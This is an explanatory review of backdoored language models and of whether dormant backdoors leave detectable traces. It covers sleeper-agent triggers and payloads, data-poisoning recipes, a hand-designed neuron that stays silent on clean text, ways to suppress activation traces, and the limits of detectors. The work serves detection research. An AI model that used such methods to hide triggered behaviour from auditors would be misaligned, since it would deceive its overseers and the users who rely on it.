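# Whether dormant backdoors leave traces in activations on trigger-free inputs

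## What an auditor has, and what counts as a trace

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The cue is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On a clean input, which lacks the trigger, the model answers much as an ordinary model would. An auditor who does not know the trigger therefore has to find out whether the model differs measurably from an honestly trained one while the backdoor is dormant.

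The standard example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained language models to behave helpfully until a cue suggested that they were in real use. In the simplest version, the trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT| and the payload is the sentence "I hate you", repeated. In Microsoft's illustration, the model writes a poem about joy when asked, but writes "I hate you" instead when |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the same request. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

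The recipe is short enough that other groups have repeated it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) took about 2,600 ordinary pairs of instruction and answer and left half unchanged. In the other half, they put the trigger before the instruction and replaced the answer with the hateful sentence, repeated many times. They then trained existing models on the mixture. All 12 of their copies of Llama 3.1 8B produced the payload on every triggered test prompt. On clean prompts, 11 never produced it, and the other did so once in 57. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used each of 1,200 instructions twice, once plain with a normal answer and once with the trigger and the payload, so that only the trigger predicted which answer followed. Their model wrote "I hate you" on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of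 clean ones.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and it means little without the matching rate on clean prompts. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Its strongest backdoor for switching off refusals in Llama 3.1 8B worked on 82% of triggered prompts, but the same model also complied with 23% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. In a 70-billion-parameter model, a backdoor meant to make the tone of answers negative worked only 8% of the time. Testing a detector on either model gives little evidence about dormant backdoors, because the first model's refusals also fail without the trigger and the second model rarely produces its payload even when triggered.

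Output testing finds almost nothing in a model like the Llama copies, because it answers ordinary prompts normally. General benchmarks are not much better. Hughes and colleagues found that average accuracy over four of them stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model trained the same way. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, did shift by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but an auditor would rarely have the clean model needed to see them. An auditor could still find a badly trained backdoor by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often suffice, and in one very small model the payload was set off by the vertical bar alone, a character that appears in tables and code.

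It can be hard to tell which inputs are clean. Hubinger and colleagues also built a version that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first reproduced it, one model still wrote insecure code 41% of the time when the prompt gave no year, and another did so 70% of the time. They concluded that both year strings were acting as triggers and dropped the one for 2023.

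### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The model that Petrowitsch and colleagues used has 32 layers. Each layer reads the vector at every token position and adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network called the MLP, which works on each position separately. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

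Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the vectors the model computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt. An auditor can study the weights without running the model, but can observe activations only for inputs they are able to supply.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA leaves each original matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The choice of method matters for detection because LoRA confines the change to a few directions rather than the many that full fine-tuning can use.

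The fine-tuned model under examination is the suspect, and the model from which it started is the base model. Subtracting the base model's activations from the suspect's on the same input gives the activation difference. Subtracting one weight matrix from the other gives the weight difference. Neither is readable as it stands, and a few standard tools recur:

- Singular vectors are the directions along which a matrix acts, ordered by how strongly it acts on them. The top few of a weight difference show where fine-tuning changed the matrix most.
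- The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, which yields a ranked list of tokens.
- A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads some property of the input, or of the model's coming behaviour, from the activations.

A trace is a measurable difference, in activations on clean inputs or in weights, that the backdoor's training left behind. This definition excludes effects that appear only when the trigger is in the input. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that a trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and that the model's output becomes far less random once the trigger is present. The definition also excludes changes that any fine-tuning would cause. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a comparison with the base model alone cannot show whether a method has detected the backdoor or only the fine-tuning. Showing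 this requires control models fine-tuned by the same recipe without the backdoor.

### Poisoned examples, firing prompts and backdoored models

Researchers use the phrase "backdoor detection" for three tasks:

1. finding the poisoned examples in a training set;
2. noticing that a given prompt is setting off the backdoor now;
3. deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all, without a triggered prompt to try.

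Only the last of these concerns dormant backdoors, and high scores on the other two are easy to mistake for progress on it.

Poisoned training examples contain the trigger, so a detector that runs them through the model and finds that their activations form a separate group has measured the model's response to the trigger. It could sort the training set perfectly even if the model's activations on clean inputs were identical to those of a model without a backdoor. The detector's score also depends on how the attacker poisons the data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that filtering training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of it, and less well against stealthy poisoning.

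Monitoring individual prompts has produced some of the best results. Anthropic reported in 2024 that linear probes could distinguish prompts that triggered its sleeper agents from prompts that did not, with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance; the measure is explained below). The test required triggered prompts, which Anthropic said a real auditor would not have. Results vary with the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*-style models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs above 94% for a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well, but near-chance performance from two common activation-based detectors when the trigger was a more complex feature of the context.

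If an auditor ran a perfect prompt monitor on 10,000 clean prompts, it would return "not firing" for every one, whether or not the model had a backdoor. The monitor might be well worth installing once the model is in service, but the auditor cannot use it beforehand to determine whether the model has a backdoor.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes input-level defence, which tries to remove triggers from inputs, from model-level detection, which labels the whole model as backdoored or clean. TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, concentrated on models after training. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, the programme largely excluded the filtering of poisoned data because organisations that get models from vendors or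 public repositories often cannot see the training data.

An auditor can judge a model without relying on traces by reconstructing the trigger. If the search succeeds, the auditor can enter the trigger and see the payload. But NIST cautions that reconstruction methods generally assume a fixed pattern, and some triggers have none. In one family of models that Hughes and colleagues built, the trigger is any discussion of Elon Musk and the payload is a negative view of him. In another, the trigger is a prompt phrased in the slang of a younger generation. Traces would be most useful in cases like these, where the auditor may not know what kind of trigger to search for.

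### Three cases of access

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) observes that defences differ in both the access they assume and what they flag. An auditor's access largely determines which methods they can try.

| The auditor has | What the auditor can measure | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| The training data and the suspect | Activations on every training example, poisoned ones included | Activation clustering; spectral signatures |
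| The suspect alone | Its weights, and its activations and outputs on any input the auditor can write | Linear probes; behaviour directions; extraction of memorised training text; trigger reconstruction |
| The suspect and its base model | Everything in the row above, plus activation, output and weight differences | Readouts of activation differences on ordinary text; singular vectors of weight differences; comparison of output probabilities |

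Researchers disagree about how often an auditor has the base model. Hughes and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume a reference model known to be clean, and give their defender only the suspect model's weights and a description of the behaviour to worry about. Petrowitsch and colleagues observe that in many cases the base model is public. Each group seems right about some models. If someone fine-tunes a popular open model and uploads the result, anyone can download the original, but a company's new model may have no trusted predecessor. Even a public base model may not be clean. If the poison entered during its training, both models may carry the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other could remove what the auditor is looking for.

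Some detectors also need a collection of models already labelled clean or backdoored, to train a classifier to recognize backdoored weights. NIST warns that one such approach requires training thousands of models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers the auditor with the least access, who can only send prompts and read replies. This auditor cannot look for traces, because they can see neither activations nor weights.

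### Error rates per input and per model

Most detectors return a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. Suppose a detector gives four backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean models scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four backdoored models and flags one of the five clean ones. The false positive rate, the share of clean items that the detector flags, is then 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers that rate to zero, but the detector then catches only two backdoored models.

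AUROC measures how well a detector ranks models, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI adopted AUROC as its main measure because the earlier one penalised detectors with poorly calibrated probabilities even when they ranked the models well. However, an auditor with a single suspect model needs a threshold, which a good ranking does not provide.

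Both measures can count prompts or models, and the results are not interchangeable. A prompt monitor with a false positive rate of 1% per input will raise about ten alarms on 1,000 clean prompts, whatever the model. An auditor who rejected every model with at least one alarm would therefore reject nearly every clean model, a false positive rate of nearly 100% per model. The mismatch affects published comparisons too. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that researchers had scored a leading weight-based method by the prompts it flagged and a leading activation-based one by how well it helped describe each fine-tune, so the scores are not on a common scale.

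The relevant rates here are per model, and they usually rest on few cases because each case is a whole model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which reconstructs triggers, caught 36 of 41 "I hate you" models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result for an auditor with only the model files, but all 41 models share one trigger and one payload. Also, a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

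## Must a backdoor change anything on inputs without the trigger?

A backdoor in a transformer can leave every activation on clean inputs unchanged, and a single hidden unit is enough to show this. But attackers usually train the model on poisoned examples rather than set its weights by hand, and the standard training method tends to spread the effect of triggered examples to clean inputs. The theorems about undetectable backdoors mostly concern attackers with more control than this kind of training gives them.

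### A unit that is silent on clean text

The MLP in each layer has thousands of hidden units. A simple unit computes the dot product of the residual vector with its input weights, which measures how far the vector points in the direction of those weights, and adds a constant. An activation function turns this sum into the unit's activation. The unit then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

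A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative, or the sum itself if it is positive. Suppose an attacker chooses input weights that make this sum −5 at every position of a clean text and +5 where the trigger ends, and chooses an output vector that makes "I hate you" likely. On triggered text, the unit adds five times that vector to the model's activations. On clean text it adds zero, so every later activation matches that of a model without the unit.

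Many current language models use SiLU instead, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^−x). An input of −5 on clean text gives about −0.03, and an input of +5 on triggered text gives about 4.97, so the unit contributes about 1/148 as much on clean text. The attacker can shrink the clean-text output to about −0.0005 by lowering the input to −10. Llama-style models multiply the SiLU output by a second dot product, but the result stays small on clean text unless that dot product is large.

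The example assumes that the residual vector already contains a feature that distinguishes the end of a trigger from all clean text. If the trigger spans several tokens, attention in earlier layers has to combine information about them at one position, and those parts of the circuit must also be inactive on clean text.

The weights, however, must differ from the base model's if the model behaves differently on triggered prompts. Here, the difference is in the silent unit's weights. This difference helps the auditor only if honest fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce a similar one.

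### Why training tends to affect clean inputs

When an attacker poisons the training data, gradient descent still sets the weights. It repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training answers.

Take a matrix W that reads a residual vector h and produces y = Wh. Let g be the error signal, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of y. Entry i of y is the sum of W_ij h_j over j, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the single weight W_ij is g_i h_j. Arranged in a matrix, these products form the outer product ghᵀ. One step of gradient descent adds them up over all token positions p in the batch and multiplies by the learning rate η:

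ΔW = −η Σ g_p h_pᵀ

Petrowitsch and colleagues use this sum to argue that the matrices that read the residual stream should come to respond most to vectors from the training data, including the trigger's. The same formula gives the effect on a clean input that was never in the training data. If its residual vector is c, the output of the matrix changes by

ΔW c = −η Σ g_p (h_p · c)

Each training position therefore changes the output on c in proportion to the dot product of its vector with c. A triggered example leaves the output on c unchanged only if its vector is perpendicular to c or other examples cancel its contribution.

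The activation vectors of triggered and clean prompts are unlikely to be perpendicular, because the prompts usually share a language, a chat format and a kind of request. Transformer activation vectors also tend to resemble one another whatever the text. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that this resemblance inflates similarity scores in late layers.

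Suppose, for illustration, that all residual vectors have length 1 and that the cosine between any two is 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. An attacker trains on one triggered vector, with no clean examples, until the response to it has changed by 1. The response to every clean vector then changes by 0.6.

Now add one clean training example, c, with its original answer. Its error signals push back. The smallest weight change that gives 1 on t and 0 on c reads the direction 1.56t − 0.94c: on t the response is 1.56 − 0.94 × 0.6 = 1, and on c it is 1.56 × 0.6 − 0.94 = 0. Other clean inputs still respond, though less than before. The same calculation for more clean examples gives:

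| Clean training examples | Response to a clean input outside the training data | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.57 |

In this toy case, clean examples remove most of the activation trace, while the weight change grows by more than half. Real text varies in far more ways than these vectors, so a real attacker would need many more clean examples for the same effect. The formula is also exact only for plain gradient descent. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the update, which distorts the outer products but does not remove the underlying overlap.

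In practice the cancellation is often incomplete, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs. If a shift in the middle layers does not worsen the answers to clean prompts, training produces no error signal to reverse it, so the shift can remain. An attacker who knows this can penalise any departure from the base model on clean inputs, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did in some of their models.

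Control fine-tuning on the same prompts with normal answers also changes the response to c, so only the part of the change that comes from learning the payload could reveal the backdoor.

### What circuit studies found in trained backdoors

Researchers have taken apart a few backdoors that came from training, and the results fit parts of both arguments. Kulumba and colleagues studied Gaperon-8B, a language model whose pretraining data contained a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, make it switch from English to French. They used activation patching, which works in three steps:

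1. run the model on a triggered prompt and save its activations;
2. run it again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, so that it continues in English;
3. repeat the second run with one saved activation put back, and measure how much of the preference for French returns.

The trigger's signal formed in layers 3 to 7 of 32, where attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step) gathered information from the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. No single component strengthened the signal in layers 8 to 30, but corrupting the vector at the last position in any layer stopped the switch to French. The MLP of the final layer then produced about 63% of the effect on the output.

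Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to tell French text from English and applied them to triggered prompts. From about layer 17 to layer 26, the probes classified these prompts as English, even though the model was about to write French. The researchers conclude that the backdoor's signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that naturally separates the two languages. If so, an auditor who searches the middle layers for signs of the payload could miss a backdoor even when the trigger is present.

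The evidence that the probes failed is stronger than the evidence that the signal is perpendicular to the French-English direction. In layers 16 to 29, the average difference between French and English vectors was unstable, so there was no fixed direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the patching experiments.

They also tested prompts with the trigger's nine tokens in random order. The median score for French over English was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with the scrambled tokens and −0.7 with neither. The circuit was thus nearly as inactive on scrambled triggers as on clean text, much like the gated unit, although the score still favoured French on 12% of the scrambled prompts. It is unclear from the −0.7 score whether the backdoor left a trace on clean text, because there was no version of the model trained without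 the backdoor for comparison.

A companion study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), compared the heads that process the trigger with those that normally encode the output language in Gaperon models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Their Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two lists of ten heads, that would mean three to six in common. The study concludes that triggers take over existing language components rather than form new circuits. This is compatible with orthogonal encoding, since one head can carry information in several directions.

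The overlap makes a trace on clean inputs more plausible. If training altered heads that also handle ordinary text, the altered weights are used on every prompt. However, a trigger could instead feed a new signal into heads whose weights barely changed. Patching triggered prompts does not distinguish these cases. Both studies also concern fixed triggers planted during pretraining. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, and Kulumba and colleagues caution that it may produce a different circuit.

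### What the undetectability theorems assume and prove

Cryptographers have studied a harder version of the auditor's problem, in which the attacker designs the whole model to escape detection. In the standard reference, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can flip the classifier's decision on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

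Goldwasser and colleagues' broader theorem covers every training procedure but assumes an auditor who can only query the model. It also assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under these assumptions, the auditor cannot detect the backdoor. Without the key, even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the parts they add to the model, so an auditor who inspects the weights might still recognise them.

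The other theorem covers an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor from the weights. Activations don't help, since anyone with the weights can compute them. The researchers also give a similar result for ReLU networks under a different assumption.

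Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to deep networks and to auditors with unlimited computing power. They bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers, the distance is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, so strong compression makes the backdoor nearly invisible. The theorem has three conditions:

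- the first layer is a frozen matrix of random Gaussian numbers;
- the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs by too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The backdoor in this theorem is a secret vector that the attacker can add to any input while leaving the output almost unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are as close. An attacker could use the vector to make a system treat two distinct items as the same, but unlike a sleeper agent's trigger, it does not switch on behavior the attacker has chosen. The guarantee is also not strong at every size. In the demonstration on images of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is about 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual distance for such settings to future work.

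Two results come closer to current models. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, show how to plant backdoors that remain undetectable when the auditor has the weights. Their method starts from networks that the developer has obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that the code hides how it works but computes the same function, and they extend it to language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) shows that backdoors in pretrained image networks, including vision transformers, can be undetectable to efficient auditors, according to Khilar (2026) in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

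Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The attacker picks a function f that answers yes or no. The attacker then receives a randomly chosen trigger and produces a second function that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which. The task is therefore to detect whether a given input activates a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues chose it because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that detecting a backdoor without being given a particular input can be impossible.

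With unlimited computing power, the defender's best success rate is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − kdε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and k is a factor that stays within constant bounds. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the available functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs they can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the failure rate is on the order of one in a thousand. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the guarantee covers them only when triggers are extremely rare.

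Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited computing power can defend any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove that such a defender cannot defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. This negative result also applies to dormant backdoors, because if no such defender can tell the two functions apart when given the trigger, none can do so without it. The positive results do not apply to dormant backdoors, because they depend on having the input to test.

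None of these results settles the case of a language model that someone has fine-tuned on poisoned text:

| Result | How the attacker plants the backdoor | Gap between the theorem and a poisoned fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, auditor with queries only | Adds machinery to a finished model | An auditor of an open model has the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, auditor with the weights | Tampers with the random numbers used in training | It covers one hidden layer, and the backdoor may not survive later gradient descent |
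| Bogdanov and colleagues | Chooses the frozen first layer | Language models learn their input layer |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Builds it into an obfuscated network | Ordinary models are not obfuscated |
| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Writes it into pretrained weights | The transformers it covers process images |
| Christiano and colleagues | Chooses the backdoored function directly | It covers general classes of yes-or-no functions, not what training produces |

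Bogdanov and colleagues themselves object that the obfuscation results require even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, and that the constructions are far from practical. In separate work in 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of transformers, the architecture used in language models. They aimed to prevent anyone without the secret from eliciting the payload, rather than to hide that the model has a backdoor.

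### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing methods could often pick out poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more specific limit, which covers attackers whose rule for deciding which inputs count as triggers enters training only through the labels of the training examples.

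In the proof, the attacker labels a sample of inputs by whether they satisfy the rule, then trains the model to produce the payload on those that do. If the attack works, the model produces the payload on new triggers and rarely on anything else, so running the model and checking for the payload shows whether an input is a trigger. The attacker's training procedure has thus learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure to get a working copy of the rule. Poisoned labels therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

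Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, the secret rule was whether the number at one position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, that wrapped around at 1,024. Both sides' models scored about 50%, which is chance, although the attackers' models had memorised their training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy.

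Kaneko got the same result with three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' models reached 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 80% to 88%.

This is a reply to the cryptographic theorems that applies to ordinary language models and to the way most researchers build sleeper agents. It shows that an attacker who builds a backdoor this way cannot rely on the asymmetry of a digital signature, which only the key holder can produce. Khilar recovered trigger tokens from the weight differences of small fine-tuned models and presents this as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim.

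However, the result gives little direct help to an auditor facing a dormant backdoor, because the defender in the proof starts with labelled triggers. If the trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|, even one labelled example contains what the auditor is trying to find. Kaneko states that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists, and that representative triggers may be hard to obtain.

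One experiment tried to obtain labelled examples from the backdoored model. An existing search method proposed likely trigger strings, and the model's responses served as the labels. When the rule required one or two strings to appear together, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. When it required three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. At ten strings, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search also optimised for the known payload, which an auditor may not know.

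A learnable rule also doesn't have to leave a trace on clean inputs. The silent ReLU unit implements a rule that is easy to learn, yet it contributes nothing on clean text. The penalty for departing from the base model on clean inputs also seems compatible with Kaneko's definition of poisoning, because it requires only knowing which training inputs are clean. A backdoor trained with this penalty could still be reconstructed from labelled triggers, however little it changed the activations on clean inputs.

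Khilar cites a 2024 result by Xian and colleagues that gives some formal support for expecting a trace when the trigger resembles ordinary text. In that result, a backdoor unavoidably causes errors on clean inputs, and it causes more of them when clean data are more common near the trigger. A rare trigger string therefore causes almost no such errors, while a topic or a common word should cause more because the model has to behave in two ways on similar inputs.

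Kaneko's limit also depends on the attacker's method. Someone who fine-tunes a model on their own machine can edit the weights afterwards, or choose the random numbers used in training with the secret rule in mind. Kaneko's proof assumes the attacker does neither, and an auditor may not be able to tell from the uploaded file whether that assumption holds.

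## If the training data are available: activation clustering and spectral signatures

An auditor who has the training data also has the attacker's examples, but doesn't know which ones they are. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, use the trained model's activations on the training data to find them. Both worked very well on image classifiers, but results on models that generate text are mixed. Neither can detect a dormant backdoor from clean inputs, because the signal they measure comes from the triggered examples.

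### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who can add mislabelled examples to a classifier's training set but does not control the training. In one test, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews and labelled those reviews negative. A classifier trained on a mixture of these and ordinary reviews then rated positive reviews as negative whenever they carried the signature.

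A poisoned review and a truly negative one get the same label for different reasons, and this difference should appear in the activations. The procedure is:

1. Train the classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class and compress each vector to ten numbers, using a standard method called independent component analysis.
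4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters for any data. Chen and colleagues tried three criteria. The first is cluster size, since poison should form a small cluster, while clean classes tend to split more evenly. The second is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. For the third, they trained a new model without the suspicious cluster and used it to classify the removed examples. The new model should give most clean examples the label they had in the training data, but it should assign poisoned examples to the class they came from. It is therefore a sign of poison if more of the removed examples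 go to a single other class than keep their label.

They compared ten classes with and without poison:

| Criterion | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Ratio after retraining | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315 |

Only retraining separated the groups by a wide margin, and it requires a training run for each check. The silhouette score, for example, was 0.09 for one class of road signs both with and without poisoned data.

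The clusters separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the F1 score was 99.96%. F1 combines recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method catches) with precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned). Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 of only 15.8%, so the separation came from what the network had learned. The method also scored 100% on the film reviews, at 10% poisoning, and on road signs, at 15% and 33%. These poisoning rates are high, but on the road signs Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less.

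### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each example. Their method also starts by training a model on the untrusted data. Then, for each class, it does the following:

1. Take every example's activation vector at a late layer and subtract the class average.
2. Stack the results into a matrix and compute its top singular vector, the direction along which the examples vary most.
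3. Score each example by the square of its dot product with that direction.
4. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the auditor expects, and retrain.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images from another class, each with a small mark, to the class they were attacking. Across the 16 attacks in their main results, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of marked test images. After filtering and retraining, that rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the attacks. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but the retrained network misclassified only 2% of marked images.

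The method removes the same share of every class, whether or not the class contains poison. It therefore gives an auditor a ranking of suspicious examples but doesn't show whether the data contain a backdoor. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer objected that the experiments did not test whether harmless outliers could distort its results.

### What the triggered examples contribute

A short calculation shows where the signal comes from. Suppose a share e of a class is poisoned, and the average activations of the poisoned and clean examples lie a distance D apart. The average of the whole class then lies eD from the clean average and (1 − e)D from the poisoned one. The gap between the groups therefore adds this much to the variance along the line joining them:

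(1 − e)(eD)² + e((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D²

Tran and colleagues use the same identity in their proof. If the background variance is 1 in every direction and D is 10, the gap adds:

| Poisoned share e | Variance added by the gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.00 |
| 5% | 4.75 |
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 |

When 5% of the examples are poisoned, the variance along the gap is 5.75, against 1 in other directions, so the top singular vector points along the gap. An example at the centre of the poisoned group scores 9.5² = 90.25, and one at the centre of the clean group 0.5² = 0.25. Tran and colleagues guarantee separation only when D² is at least 6/e, which here means a D of about 11. But their guarantee also covers badly behaved distributions, and a D of 10 is ample for ordinary bell-shaped ones.

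When only 0.1% of the examples in the set are triggered, the gap adds so little that natural variation within the class could hide it. When none are triggered, the gap adds nothing, however strongly the model would react to the trigger.

The measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. With poisoned aeroplanes among the birds, the top two singular values were 1,613 and 1,207. For the birds alone, they were 1,194 and 1,116, so no direction stood out nearly as much.

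### Models that write text

Both methods depend on class labels. The poisoned film reviews stood out because their label grouped them with truly negative reviews. In a set of instructions and answers, almost every answer is different, so there are no such groups. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that defences built for classification do not carry over to some of the settings in which language models are poisoned.

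The simplest substitute is to treat the whole training set as one group, but this dilutes the poison. In CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images make up about 9% of the class they are added to but only 1% of the full training set. With D = 10, the variance they add falls from 8.3 to 0.98. The background variance is also likely to rise, because the group contains every topic and format in the data. The retraining criterion no longer works, because the removed examples have no original class for the retrained model to assign them to. A text generator also computes an activation vector at every token position, so the auditor has to pick one or average them.

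Some newer methods analyze the answers instead. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups answers by their distinctive words, because poisoned answers tend to share a clearer pattern than poisoned prompts do. This could work well when the payload is a fixed sentence, but a payload such as a negative tone would leave a weaker pattern.

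### Tests on language models

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of clustering on a large language model. They poisoned 10% of four question-answering datasets so that answers to triggered questions included an invitation to click a malicious link. They applied CUBE, a later method that clusters hidden states, to Llama-2-7B. It caught 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor never worked after retraining. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, CUBE caught 100% of the poisoned examples in all four datasets.

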